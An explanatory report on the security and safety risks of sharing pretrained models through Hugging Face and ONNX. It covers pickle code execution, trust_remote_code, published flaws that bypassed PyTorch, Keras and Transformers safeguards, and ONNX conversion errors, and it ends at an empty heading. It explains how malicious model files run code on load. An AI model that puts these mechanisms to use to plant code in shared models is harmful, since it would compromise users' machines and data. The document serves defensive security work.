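# Sharing Pretrained Models through Hugging Face and ONNX: Security and Safety Risks

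## What are Hugging Face and ONNX, and what do you get when you download a model?

Hugging Face is a US company that runs the largest model hub, an online service where anyone can publish or download trained AI models. ONNX, short for Open Neural Network Exchange, is a file format that lets a model built in one piece of software run in another. A developer might download a model from the hub, adapt it to a task, convert it to ONNX and ship it inside an app. This can save months of work, but it also puts files from strangers on the developer's machine. Some of those files may contain program code, and most of the rest is numbers that nobody can check by reading.

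At the start of September 2026, the hub held more than 3 million models and 500,000 datasets and had over 18 million users, according to the post announcing that the chipmaker Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). Less than a year earlier, Hugging Face's *huggingface_hub v1.0* (2025) reported 2 million public models.

### Why people reuse models

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. A large language model has billions of them. Training means repeatedly running the network on examples, measuring how wrong its outputs are, and adjusting the weights to make them less wrong. A pretrained model is a network that someone else has already trained, usually on a large, general dataset. If the developer lets anyone download the weights and run the model, it is called an open-weight model.

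Most users could not repeat the training because it takes too much computing power, data and skill. Running the finished network takes far less, and sometimes a laptop is enough. Adapting it also takes fairly few resources, because the user only trains it a little further on a small set of examples, which is known as fine-tuning. For example, a clinic that wants to sort incoming letters by department can start from a model that already handles ordinary English and fine-tune it on a few thousand labeled letters.

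According to Hugging Face, before the hub existed, researchers kept models on their own machines and shared them through Google Drive links that often broke. At first the hub mainly hosted models that worked with Transformers, the company's open-source Python library for loading and running them. In late 2020 the company moved the downloading code into a separate package that any other library could use. By October 2025 that package had 113.5 million downloads a month, and over 200,000 software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub depended on it. A good deal of software therefore downloads models from Hugging Face for people who have never visited the site.

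### Inside a repository

Each model on the hub has its own repository, a folder managed with Git, the tool programmers use to track changes in source code. The owner can replace files at any time, and the repository's history records each change with its own identifier.

jifengwu2k (2026), in *Hugging Face Model Repositories*, lists the files that a typical repository contains. For a language model they do the following jobs:

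- `model-00001-of-00006.safetensors` and its siblings hold the weights, which make up nearly all of the download. Large models come in several pieces, or shards, and an index file maps each named block of weights to the right shard. One example in Hugging Face's *Loading models* has six shards that add up to about 29 GB.
- `config.json` is the configuration. It records the type of network and its dimensions, such as the number of layers.
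- `tokenizer.json`, `tokenizer_config.json` and `special_tokens_map.json` belong to the tokenizer, which cuts text into short pieces (tokens) and replaces each with a number. They hold the vocabulary, the longest input the model can accept, and the special tokens that mark things like the start of a text, as Hugging Face explains.
- The chat template, usually stored with the tokenizer, is a small text program that turns a conversation into the exact input the model reads.
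- `generation_config.json` sets defaults for producing text, for instance how much randomness to allow.
- Python files are optional. They appear when the network has a design that the standard library does not cover.
- `README.md` is the model card, the page a visitor sees first.

A downloaded model always needs code to run it, because the weights and configuration do not fully describe the model. As jifengwu2k points out, a weight file contains named blocks of numbers, and the names are only conventions until some code interprets them. The configuration gives settings for that code but does not spell out the calculation. The code comes either from a library the user has installed or from the repository itself.

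The chat template, an easily overlooked part of the download, marks where the user's message stops and the reply should begin. These markers are necessary because even a chat model only continues a sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* compares two models fine-tuned from the same base, Mistral-7B. One encloses each user message between opening and closing markers, while the other, Zephyr, puts a label before each speaker's turn. Either model would perform much worse with the wrong markers. Everything a user types in a chat passes through the template before reaching the model, and whoever publishes the repository can edit the template.

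Model cards are supposed to describe what a model is for, how its makers trained and tested it, and where it fails. A block of metadata at the top lists the license, the datasets and any parent model. But the card is ordinary text written by the uploader. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected data on 1.86 million models from the hub and found that only 67% had a card. The median card was about 238 words long.

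### Pickle, safetensors, GGUF and ONNX

A program saves a model by writing the objects in its memory to a file (serialization) and loads it by rebuilding those objects from the file (deserialization). Four file formats come up often.

Pickle is Python's own serialization format, and PyTorch, the most popular framework for building neural networks, traditionally used it to save weights. A pickle file is a small program that runs when someone loads it, so it can carry an attacker's code.

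Safetensors is Hugging Face's replacement. Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* specifies the layout. The first eight bytes give the length of a header, which lists each block of numbers with its name, number type, shape and position in the file. The numbers follow, with no gaps allowed, so nobody can hide a second file between the blocks. A 100 MB cap on the header keeps a malformed file from using up the computer's memory. The file contains nothing to execute, but the library does not check the values of the numbers. Safetensors is now the default format on the hub, and since April 2026 it has belonged to the PyTorch Foundation, part of the nonprofit Linux Foundation, as Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) announced.

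GGUF is a format that stores a language model, its metadata, and its chat template in a single file for use on a person's own computer. It is the format used by llama.cpp, a program that Georgi Gerganov released in March 2023. Willison (2026) recounts in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI* that the original aim was to run a model on a MacBook using 4-bit quantization. Quantization means storing each weight with fewer bits. A model with 7 billion weights takes about 14 GB at the usual 16 bits per weight and about 3.5 GB at 4 bits, but loses some accuracy. Gerganov's team joined Hugging Face in February 2026, so the company now employs the developers of the main local format and runs the hub that distributes it.

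An ONNX file stores a model's weights along with its calculation, which is represented as a graph of standard operations such as matrix multiplication. Software that implements those operations can run the model without the Python code that originally defined it.

### What one line of code sets off

Loading a model from the hub usually takes one line: the user calls a function named `from_pretrained` and gives it the repository's name. For a typical language model in Transformers, roughly this happens:

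1. The library looks up the repository and downloads whatever files it needs and does not yet have. It puts them in a cache on the user's disk. Since 2022 other libraries that use the hub have shared that cache.
2. It reads the configuration to find out which kind of network this is, and picks the matching Python class, the code that defines the layers and the arithmetic in them. Normally the class is already part of Transformers. If the model depends on Python files in the repository instead, the user has to set an option called `trust_remote_code`, and the library then downloads those files and runs them.
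3. It builds an empty network of the right shape, with random or placeholder numbers where the weights will go.
4. It opens the weight files, choosing safetensors if the repository has them. It matches each block of numbers by name to its place in the network, as Hugging Face describes, and sends it to the processor that will do the computing.
5. A similar call loads the tokenizer and the chat template. After that the model is ready for a conversation.

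The library loads the latest version of a model unless the user specifies another, so the same line of code can load different files if the owner changes them. For this reason, Hugging Face recommends specifying an exact version for models that include their own Python code. It also urges extra care with these models, even though the hub scans every repository for malware.

### Where ONNX came from

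Microsoft noted in 2017 that the many frameworks for building neural networks had similar capabilities, but each had its own format for representing a model. This caused companies the most trouble when they turned a research model into a product. Facebook's researchers liked PyTorch for its flexibility, while its product teams ran models in Caffe2, which was tuned for speed and for phones. According to Quiñonero Candela (2017), in *Facebook and Microsoft introduce new open ecosystem for interchangeable AI frameworks*, organizations in this position made researchers work in the production system or translated models by hand.

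Developers can move models between systems by writing a translator for every pair of systems or by agreeing on a common format. *Interoperability in Deep Learning* (Jajal, Kocinare et al., 2023) describes this choice as a trade-off, since direct translators allow more customization but a common format scales better. Suppose there are 6 frameworks and 5 targets to run models on, such as phones, servers and particular chips. Direct translation needs 6 × 5 = 30 translators. With a common format, each framework needs one exporter and each target needs one runtime (the program that executes the model), which makes 6 + 5 = 11 components. Adding a seventh framework would take five more translators with direct translation, but only one more exporter with a common format. Chipmakers also benefit because they can tune their hardware for one format and serve every framework that exports to it. However,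 a bug in a popular exporter or runtime affects everyone who relies on it.

Exporting a model to ONNX is closer to rewriting it than copying it. The converter loads the model, replaces each operation with ONNX equivalents, simplifies the graph, saves it and runs some checks. For example, PyTorch's function for finding the largest value in each row becomes two ONNX operators.

PyTorch models were an extra problem because they are programs with branches and loops rather than fixed graphs. Facebook first used a tracer, which runs the program once and records the operations. Quiñonero Candela gives an example of a program that doubles *y* to get *x*, then either adds *x* and *y* or multiplies them, depending on a condition. If the condition is true during the recorded run, the exported graph contains the doubling and the addition but not the multiplication. With *y* = 3, the graph always gives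 9, while the original program could also give 18. This often does no harm, because in many networks the condition has the same result every time, but the early tracer could not handle models where the result varied.

Facebook and Microsoft announced ONNX on September 7, 2017. By December, Facebook's *onnx v1 released* (2017) described the first full version as ready for production. Amazon's cloud division was a partner, and chipmakers including Intel, Nvidia and Qualcomm supported the project. In November 2019 the project moved to the LF AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, so that no single vendor would own the standard (LF AI Foundation, 2019). The project is still active. *ONNX v1.21.0 Released* (Fehlner, 2026) describes an April 2026 release that added version 26 of the operator set, or opset, and support for 2-bit numbers.

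Jajal and colleagues surveyed 92 Hugging Face users, mostly experienced engineers. About 42% used ONNX, and 41% used no conversion tool. Only 4% of those invited replied, so these figures are a rough guide to how widely ONNX is used.

The ONNX project also used to run its own download site, the ONNX Model Zoo, a GitHub collection of ready-made models in ONNX format. It included notebooks that linked to the training data and the original papers. The project has since retired the site in favor of Hugging Face, where ONNX Model Zoo's *legacy_models* repository holds 580 GB of the old files.

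### How one model becomes thousands

Many repositories on the hub hold derivatives of existing models. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* distinguishes four kinds. A fine-tune has had further training. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that works on top of the original ones. A quantized version stores the weights with fewer bits, and a merge combines the weights of two or more models. Converting a model to another format, say from safetensors to GGUF, also produces a derivative, and is often done together with quantization.

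The numbers grow quickly because derivatives have derivatives of their own. If 300 people fine-tune a popular model, and others then publish four quantized or converted copies of each result, the model has 1,500 derivatives. Laufer and colleagues traced the full, modest-sized family of IBM's language model Granite 3.1. The original had 18 direct descendants, 5 fine-tunes and 13 quantized versions. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, had descendants themselves, yet the family came to 146 derivatives over five generations. Some other families on the hub ran nearly 40 generations deep.

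People often download modified models from Hugging Face. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that fine-tuned models accounted for 21% of downloads, models with continued pretraining for 16% and quantized models for 4%. About 7% went to models that had gone through at least two rounds of modification.

Documentation gets thinner from parent model to derivative. In Laufer and colleagues' data, a parent's model card was on average about twice as long as its child's, and around 30% of derivatives had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated." The family trees are also incomplete because they include only the relationships that uploaders recorded, so a derivative looks like an original if its maker left the parent's name off the card.

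### Whom the user is trusting

Take someone who downloads a quantized chat model to run on a laptop. The person probably picked it by name, or by its number of downloads, and may recognize the company that trained the original. Up to six parties have had a hand in what runs on that laptop:

- The original developer chose the training data and produced the first set of weights.
- The modifier fine-tuned or merged those weights, and may have changed the model's behavior in ways the card does not mention.
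- The uploader, who may be neither of these people, assembled the files, wrote the card and can still replace any of them.
- The hub stores the files, controls which accounts can change them and delivers them to the user.
- The converter rewrote the model into GGUF, ONNX or some other format. This means both the conversion software and whoever ran it.
- The runtime reads the file on the user's own machine and carries out the calculation, with whatever access to that machine the user's account has.

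## How can loading a model run an attacker's code?

Loading a model can run an attacker's code because some model files are programs, and others name code that the loading library fetches and runs. That code has the same access to the computer as the person loading the model, so it can copy passwords and private files or install other software. It usually runs before the user gives the model any input. Safer formats and settings now block the best-known attacks. But between early 2025 and early 2026, researchers found ways around three of the main safety settings, and some libraries turn such settings off.

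### A pickle file is a program

Almost all the malicious models that researchers have found on Hugging Face use pickle. A pickle file contains a program, which is a list of instructions for a simple imaginary computer called the pickle machine. Python simulates this machine when it loads the file. According to comments in Python's source code, the machine carries out each instruction once, from first to last, and cannot loop, test a condition or do arithmetic. It keeps the objects it is working on in a stack, where instructions add and remove objects at the top. When the machine reaches the STOP instruction, the object on top of the stack is the loaded object.

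Two of this limited machine's instructions let it use Python code outside itself, as Trail of Bits' *Never a dill moment* (2021) explains. GLOBAL imports a Python function or class by name, and REDUCE calls it. The file traced below is a simplified version of an example in Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*. It contains a short text, "my data," preceded by instructions that make the loader print "hello."

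| Step | Instruction | What the pickle machine does | Stack afterwards (top on the right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GLOBAL, with the name `print` | Imports Python's `print` function and puts it on the stack | `print` |
| 2 | MARK | Puts down a marker | `print`, marker |
| 3 | UNICODE, with the text "hello" | Puts the text on the stack | `print`, marker, "hello" |
| 4 | TUPLE | Bundles everything above the marker as arguments and removes the marker | `print`, ("hello") |
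| 5 | REDUCE | Takes off the function and its arguments, calls the function and puts the result on the stack. "hello" appears on the screen | `None` (an empty result) |
| 6 | UNICODE, with the text "my data" | Puts the text on the stack | `None`, "my data" |
| 7 | STOP | Hands back the top object, "my data" | |

The user gets the expected text, but loading the file also calls `print`, whose empty result stays lower in the stack, unused. In a real model, step 6 would be the many instructions that rebuild the weights, and the model would then work normally. If step 1 named a function that runs operating-system commands, step 5 would run a command.

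Pickle stores the names of functions, not their code, so an attacker can only call functions that already exist on the victim's computer. In practice this hardly limits the attacker, because Python's built-in `exec` function runs any text as a program. Hugging Face's example uses `exec`. Importing a module can also be enough, because Python runs the module's code when it imports it.

The format has these features because Python objects can be complicated. A class can define a method called `__reduce__`, which names a function and the arguments needed to rebuild the object. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a block of weights whose rebuilding function reads the numbers from a file. Legitimate models therefore use GLOBAL and REDUCE too, so a loader cannot simply refuse both. Storing names also means that if a developer fixes a bug in a class, old files load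 with the fixed version.

With version 2.3, released in 2003, Python's developers stopped claiming that loading a stranger's pickle might be safe. Python's manual page for *pickle* includes the warning "Only unpickle data you trust." In 2021 the security company Trail of Bits demonstrated the danger for AI by taking a model from PyTorch's official tutorial and adding instructions that list the files in the user's current folder and send them to a remote server. It also pointed out that such code could alter the model while loading it, depending on the computer's name or time zone, so a model could pass a test on one machine and behave differently on another.

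### Restricted loading in PyTorch

PyTorch has a setting called `weights_only` that limits what a pickle file can do. The loader checks every name the file tries to import against a list of approved functions and classes, and stops with an error if a name isn't on the list. The example above would fail at step 1, because `print` has no part in rebuilding weights. PyTorch introduced the setting in version 1.13 (2022) and turned it on by default in version 2.6.

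The approved list is short, so the loader also rejects harmless models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 of the most popular repositories that offered only pickle files. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one file needed something that was not on the list, often from a major library such as NumPy or Transformers. People downloaded those 219 repositories 79.6 million times in a month. One example is a model that finds names in English text, made with the flair library. Flair's loading function turns the restriction off so its models will load. Kellas and colleagues concluded that this model was harmless, but only after reading its instructions and flair's source code, which few users would do.

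Ji'an Zhou found that a crafted file could run commands even with the `weights_only` restriction on, and the flaw became public in April 2025. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. The flaw affects PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, and version 2.6.0 fixes it. Zhou's advisory, which Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434* reproduces, notes that PyTorch's documentation had treated the setting as safe. Users of those older versions had to turn it on themselves, so the flaw affected people who had taken the recommended precaution.

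Kellas and colleagues tried to make restricted loading more precise with PickleBall, a tool that reads the source code of the library used to make a model and works out which functions that library's harmless models need. In their test, it blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless ones. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) found that 36 of the harmless models PickleBall failed to load were from the YOLO family, which detects objects in images. Some of these need `getattr`, a function that fetches any part of an object by name, but allowing it would also help attackers.

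### Why safetensors has nothing to run

Safetensors avoids the problem because the format has no instruction for importing or calling a function. The loader only copies numbers into memory according to the header. If an attacker wrote `print` in the header, the loader would treat it as the name of a block of weights.

A programming error in the loader could still be dangerous, but a simple format makes such errors less likely. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports on an outside review of the code. It also reports that safetensors files load around 100 times faster on an ordinary processor, which gives users a reason to switch besides security.

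Two estimates of how much of the hub uses safetensors differ so much that they can hardly both be right. Laufer and colleagues, in their 2025 survey, put it at 6.6% of the models released with weights. *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification* (2025) cites a figure of over 700,000 models, which would be more than a third of the 1.86 million in that survey.

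Studies of popular models are more useful here, because they cover what people actually download. They count pickle files, which is the other side of the same question:

- In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues checked 16,661 repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, and about 44.9% contained pickle files. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 29 came only as pickle.
- Qin and colleagues looked at 10,023 repositories with more than 1,000 downloads a month, all created between July 2025 and June 2026. Only 929 of them (9.3%) contained pickle files.

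The drop from 45% to 9% exaggerates the change, since only the earlier study included old repositories. The drop still suggests that most new popular models avoid pickle. Prominent exceptions remain, including a file from OpenAI with 7.2 million downloads a month.

Many repositories offer both pickle and safetensors files. In the March 2025 data, these repositories had 1.7 billion downloads a month, compared with more than 400 million for repositories with only pickle. Transformers loads safetensors when it can, so many of those 1.7 billion downloads probably didn't result in anyone opening a pickle file. Other software may load the pickle file instead.

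Safetensors also protects only the weights. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) argues that sharing weights alone shifts what users must trust, because they still need the network's design, any unusual layers and the code that prepares the input.

### Python files in the repository

When a model depends on Python files in its repository, the `auto_map` setting in `config.json` pairs each object the library has to build, such as the model or its configuration, with a class in a named Python file. If the user has set `trust_remote_code=True`, Transformers downloads that file, imports it and builds the model from the class. Importing the file runs it, so an attacker's code can run even if the model doesn't work. An `auto_map` entry can also point to a different repository, so a user who checks the files on the model's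 page would not see the code there.

In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) measured how common this is on five hubs. On four of them, they counted repositories that had a custom-code tag or contained a Python file with a name that loading libraries look for. On the fifth, OpenMMLab, they counted every repository because the hub has its own loading library.

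| Hub | Share with custom code | Repositories with custom code | All repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 1.7% | 36,697 | 2,107,935 |
| ModelScope | 4.6% | 3,193 | 68,736 |
| OpenCSG | 3.2% | 6,165 | 192,556 |
| PyTorch Hub | 100% | 26 | 26 |
| OpenMMLab | 100% | 16 | 16 |

A small share of Hugging Face repositories appear to need custom code, but the number has grown quickly. Publishers created fewer than 100 such repositories a month in late 2022 and 4,898 in April 2025. These counts may be somewhat high because they rely on file names, and a repository can contain a file with a matching name that the library never uses.

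The researchers then narrowed 128,487 Python files to the 67,009 that could run during loading and checked these with four scanning tools. On Hugging Face, each tool flagged between 4.6% and 7.7% of the repositories with custom code. Most of these flags are weak evidence of danger. For one tool, 78% of the findings were `assert` statements, an ordinary way to catch programming mistakes. For the tool that looks for known malware, 83% of the matches were with a 3D graphics file format. The study found no clear sign of embedded malware, though such tools can miss code written to evade them.

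A third tool, Semgrep, found more worrying results, including 1,737 cases of unsafe deserialization and 517 of programs that run text as code. Custom code can therefore reintroduce the risks of pickle even when a repository stores its weights in safetensors.

Siddiq and colleagues also read 612 online discussions about the trust settings. Many developers thought `trust_remote_code` only let the library read extra information about the model. Others confused it with choosing a fixed version. Fixing the version stops the owner from swapping in new code later, but it doesn't help if the code was malicious from the start. None of the five hubs offered full sandboxing, which would run a model's code in a sealed-off environment.

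### Keras and its Lambda layers

Keras, a framework often used with Google's TensorFlow, can save a model's design and weights together. For most layers, it needs to save only a name and a few settings with the weights, because Keras already contains the layer's code. The Lambda layer, however, lets a developer use any Python function as a layer, for example to rescale the brightness of an image. To save it, Keras writes the function's compiled code into the model file, and anyone who later runs the model also runs that function. An attacker's function could return its input unchanged, so that the predictions look normal, while also running malicious code.

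CVE-2024-3660, published in April 2024, describes this problem in Keras versions before 2.13. Later versions have a safe mode, on by default for the newer `.keras` format, that blocks such code from loading.

Less than a year later, researchers got past safe mode. Digregorio and colleagues describe the flaw, CVE-2025-1550, which let a `.keras` file run an attacker's code without storing any code in a Lambda layer. The attack exploited how Keras builds the components that a file names. The weakness resembles the one in pickle because the file supplies a name and the framework finds and calls whatever has that name.

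### A way around `trust_remote_code=False`

The next setting to fail was `trust_remote_code=False`, which many organizations rely on when they load models from the hub. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes CVE-2026-4372, a flaw that let a model run code despite this setting. The public record appeared on May 24, 2026, and news coverage followed in June.

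The flaw came from three design choices that did little harm separately. Transformers copied every field in a model's `config.json` into its own settings, including fields meant only for internal use. One of those internal settings selected the code for attention, the calculation a language model uses to relate the words in a text to each other. Transformers could also download fast versions of that code, called kernels, from the hub and import them. Together, these choices let an attacker use one line in a configuration file to make the library download and run the attacker's Python code. The user would see no warning, and using safetensors for the weights would not prevent the attack.

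According to Pluto Security, the flaw affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only on computers that had the optional `kernels` package installed. The official entry, MITRE's *Arbitrary Remote Code Execution ... in huggingface/transformers* (2026), lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto Security's narrower range is probably more accurate, because its researchers traced the vulnerable code to a change made in August 2025.

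*Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) repeats Pluto Security's figure of 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions, which overstates the danger. The `kernels` package had only about 1.7 million downloads in the same period, less than 1% as many. Pluto Security replies that the package is common on the powerful machines that hold the most valuable data. That may well be true, but it still leaves far fewer targets than the larger figure suggests. Pluto Security's evidence is also a demonstration, not a real attack.

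Transformers 5.3.0 fixed the flaw on March 4, 2026, nine days after Pluto Security first reported it. The library now ignores two private settings when they appear in a configuration file. It also requires `trust_remote_code=True` for any kernel from outside an official Hugging Face collection. Pluto Security would have preferred a list of permitted fields, because a list of forbidden fields works only if the developers think of every dangerous one.

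Users had little chance to learn that they needed the update. The release notes mentioned "a security vulnerability" in a single line about kernels, and the public record came 81 days later. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads.

Pluto Security compares the flaw with the one in PyTorch's `weights_only`. In both cases, the developers blocked one way to run an attacker's code but missed another, and the same is true of the Keras flaw. The company recommends that users treat loading any model as running code, whatever the settings. In practice, this means loading it in an isolated environment that holds no passwords or cloud keys and has little or no network access.

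### Why unsafe loading persists

Compatibility is one reason loading a model can still run an attacker's code. Python's developers never remove a pickle instruction, so that old files stay readable. People who convert a model to safetensors often leave the pickle version in place for older software. Library maintainers face pressure from users whose models stop loading, and turning off a restriction is the easiest way to satisfy them.

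New designs are another reason to include code in a repository. Siddiq and colleagues point out that without it, every user of a new kind of network would have to rewrite the network's code from a description. Developers often ask Hugging Face to add a design to Transformers itself. Once it is added, users no longer need the flag, but adding it takes work from the library's maintainers and happens only for some models.

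Convenience explains most of the rest. When a model will not load, adding `trust_remote_code=True` takes a few seconds, while reading the code could take hours. Framework developers have also been slow to change their defaults. Trail of Bits raised its concerns with PyTorch's maintainers in January 2021 and recommended a safer format. The maintainers agreed to consider more warnings but said that users were responsible for checking where a model came from. PyTorch turned on restricted loading by default about four years later.

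Refusing the flag has drawbacks too. Some model leaderboards do not allow the flag, and some cloud services do not run repository code. Developers who work without the flag sometimes copy the Python files and edit them by hand, which gives them a chance to read the code but means they must maintain their own version.

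## What can go wrong with an ONNX model, by accident or by design?

An ONNX model can give wrong answers because of a conversion error, or because someone added hidden operations to it. The file contains no Python, so opening it does not run a stranger's program the way opening a pickle file can. But before version 1.21.0, the ONNX library had flaws that let a crafted model read private files on the user's computer.

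### Inside an ONNX file

The ONNX specification sets out how to write a model as a graph, which types of number the graph can use, and what each built-in operator does, as Jajal and colleagues summarize it. Each node in the graph applies one operator and passes the result to later nodes. A model that sorts a clinic's letters by department might end with these three nodes:

| Operator | What goes in | What comes out |
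|---|---|---|
| MatMul | Numbers describing the letter, and stored weights | A raw score for each department |
| Add | The raw scores, and stored offsets | The final scores |
| ArgMax | The final scores | The position of the highest score |

The weights and offsets are tensors, blocks of numbers that the file stores alongside the graph. The file also records which opset the model uses, because ONNX's developers keep changing the operators. By 2023 they had published 18 opsets, with 149 additions and 217 updates. The release notes for ONNX 1.21.0, for example, list a correction that makes whole-number division drop the fraction, so −7 divided by 2 is −3, while Python's whole-number division rounds down to −4.

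ONNX saves the graph in protobuf, a general-purpose format from Google limited to 2 GB per file. Larger models, such as a language model with 7 billion weights, store their tensors in separate files, called external data. For each of these tensors, the main file lists the file name, starting position and length.

Developers can also define custom operators for calculations the built-in ones don't support. For each one, the ONNX file contains only its name and settings. The code that runs it is in a separate compiled library, which the user has to load into the runtime. Loading that library carries the same risk as running Python files from a repository.

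ONNX's standard operators include loops and conditions, but none that can start a program or use the network. A graph that uses only these operators can therefore respond differently to different inputs, but only by changing its output. A pickle file, by contrast, can call nearly any Python function but cannot loop or test a condition.

### Where converters fail

Jajal and colleagues studied 200 reported failures, 100 from PyTorch's ONNX converter and 100 from the converter for TensorFlow, drawn at random from 569 closed GitHub reports with enough detail to analyze. For each failure, they identified which stage of the conversion had gone wrong.

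| Stage | What the converter does | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Loading | Turns the original model into a graph | 11 |
| Node conversion | Replaces each operation with ONNX operators | 148 |
| Optimization | Simplifies the graph, for instance by merging neighboring operations | 19 |
| Export | Writes the file | 1 |
| Validation | Checks the file and compares its outputs with the original's | 3 |
| Unclear | | 18 |

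Node conversion accounts for 74% of the failures. It is difficult because operations in two frameworks can have similar names but slightly different meanings. If a converter replaced Python's whole-number division with ONNX's and ignored the difference in rounding, the resulting file would be valid but give wrong answers for some negative numbers.

In 56% of the reports the converter crashed, and in 33% it produced a model that ran but gave wrong results. Crashes mostly came from incompatible software and mismatched number types. Wrong models also came from mismatched number types, as well as from errors in the converter's logic. A crash is better for the user, who at least knows that the conversion failed. Because users don't report errors they haven't noticed, wrong models probably make up more than a third of all failures.

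Bug reports do not show how often conversion fails, so the researchers also ran both converters on 1,761 models from Hugging Face. In 798 of the 3,522 attempts, Hugging Face's conversion tool failed before the ONNX converter started. Only 20 of the converted models, about 1%, gave different outputs from the originals.

The results were much worse for 3,544 artificial models, which a program had generated by combining operators at random. Only 1,244 of them converted and ran, and 320 of those gave different outputs. Many of these differences may have been harmless, because the test counted any difference above 0.0000001. In the usual 32-bit format, neighboring numbers between 2 and 4 are about 0.00000024 apart, so a score in that range passes only if it matches exactly. The program that generated the models normally allows differences of up to 0.001, which is 10,000 times the test's limit.

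Of the 320 models, 312 contained a sequence of operators that never appeared in the models that converted correctly, though no single operator explained the wrong outputs. The converters' test suites included very few of these sequences. A model with an unusual design is therefore riskier to convert than a popular one, even if it uses only familiar operators.

### Newer tests of optimizers and compilers

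The optimization stage caused few of those 200 failures, but recent tests have found many faults in software that simplifies ONNX graphs. In *DiTOX*, Louloudakis and Rajan (2025) tested the ONNX Optimizer, the ONNX project's own tool for simplifying graphs, on 130 ready-made models. They compared each model's results before and after optimization. When the results differed, they applied the optimizer's 47 steps one at a time to find the faulty one.

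The optimizer crashed or produced an invalid file for 12 of the 130 models. Outputs changed in 30% of the classification models and 16.6% of the object detection models, while text models were mostly unaffected. The comparison covered each classifier's ranked list of top predictions, so some of the changes may not have affected the first one. Louloudakis and Rajan traced the problems to 15 faults, 14 of them previously unknown.

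Software can also repair some conversion errors. *FetaFix* (Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues, 2023) compared converted models with their originals and tried to fix the differences automatically. It repaired 462 of the 755 faults it detected.

Other researchers have used fuzzing, which means feeding software large numbers of generated inputs to make it fail:

- *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2025) reports 13 previously unknown bugs in ONNX Runtime, Microsoft's program for running ONNX models. Eight were in its optimizations.
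- *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing* (2026) reports six bugs in ONNX Runtime, all in the optimizer. The study found 25 bugs across three programs, and 10 of them produced wrong results without a crash.
- *Tensor-Algebraic Property Skeletons* (2026) describes an error in ONNX-MLIR, a compiler that turns ONNX graphs into code for a particular processor.

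The ONNX-MLIR error shows how hard a silent fault can be to spot. It affected an operator that rearranges the values in an image. For a small input with *a, b, c, d* in one channel and *e, f, g, h* in another, the correct output order is *a, e, b, f, c, g, d, h*. The compiled model returned *a, b, c, d, e, f, g, h*. The output had the right values in the wrong order, so in a full network the next layer would multiply most of them by weights meant for other values.

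Fuzzing deliberately produces strange models, so most users will never encounter these bugs. The more common problem with ordinary models is a conversion that works as intended but changes the numbers slightly.

### How a tiny error changes an answer

Two programs can run the same model correctly and still get slightly different results, because they do the additions in a different order and round after each one. A classifier outputs only the class with the highest score, so these small differences can change its answer when the top two scores are nearly equal. They rarely matter when one score is well above the rest.

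Suppose an image model scores 1,000 kinds of object. For one photo, "cat" gets 2.0010, "fox" gets 2.0005, and every other score is far lower. Conversion lowers the "cat" score by 0.001 to 2.0000 and leaves the other 999 scores unchanged, so the model's answer changes to "fox." The average error across all the scores is one millionth (0.001 ÷ 1,000), so the converted model would pass a test that checks only the average.

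More generally, if each score can be off by up to *e*, the answer can change only when the top two scores are within 2*e* of each other, because at worst the top score falls by *e* while the second rises by *e*. With an error of up to 0.001, the answer could change for a photo whose top two scores are 0.002 or less apart, but not for one where "cat" leads by 0.5.

*One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (Rane, 2026) measured how often this happens. The study used ONNX Runtime and three competing tools to convert four image classifiers and one model that judges whether a text is positive or negative. It then compared every converted model's answers with the original's on 7,854 images or 1,938 sentences.

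With ordinary 32-bit numbers, none of the 34 conversions changed any answers. The largest difference in any score was 0.0045, and no input was close enough to a different answer for that to matter. The result is still statistically consistent with changed answers on up to 0.04% of similar images.

One of the tools, Nvidia's TensorRT, uses a less precise number type by default. That setting changed nine answers from one of the image models. A developer who accepts the defaults may therefore wrongly think a conversion is exact.

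The changes were much larger when the tools also quantized the models to 8 bits. For two of the image models, accuracy fell by between 2.57 and 84.25 percentage points, which any basic test would catch. The changes were less obvious in ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. ONNX Runtime's 8-bit version gave a different answer from the original for 4.07% of the images, or about 320, but its accuracy fell by only 0.15 points. It corrected 102 of the original's mistakes and made 114 new ones, a net loss of 12 images. For the other hundred or so, both versions' answers were wrong.

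The choice of sample images mattered almost as much as the quantization. Quantizing a model this way requires a small set of examples, 256 in this study, to find the range of numbers each layer produces. Two 8-bit versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in these examples disagreed on 3.44% of the test images, so repeating a conversion with new examples will probably change some answers.

Rane proposes a test for such changes that takes little computation. Before converting the model, the developer finds the 200 inputs on which its top two answers score closest, then checks after conversion whether any of those 200 answers has changed. This test detected all 46 conversions that changed at least 0.5% of answers and raised no false alarms for the 35 that changed none. Testing a random set of 200 inputs missed some of the 46.

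Rane ran the phone software on desktop processors, so results on actual phones could differ. The test also requires the original model, so someone who downloads only a stranger's ONNX conversion has nothing to compare it with.

### Reading files outside the model's folder

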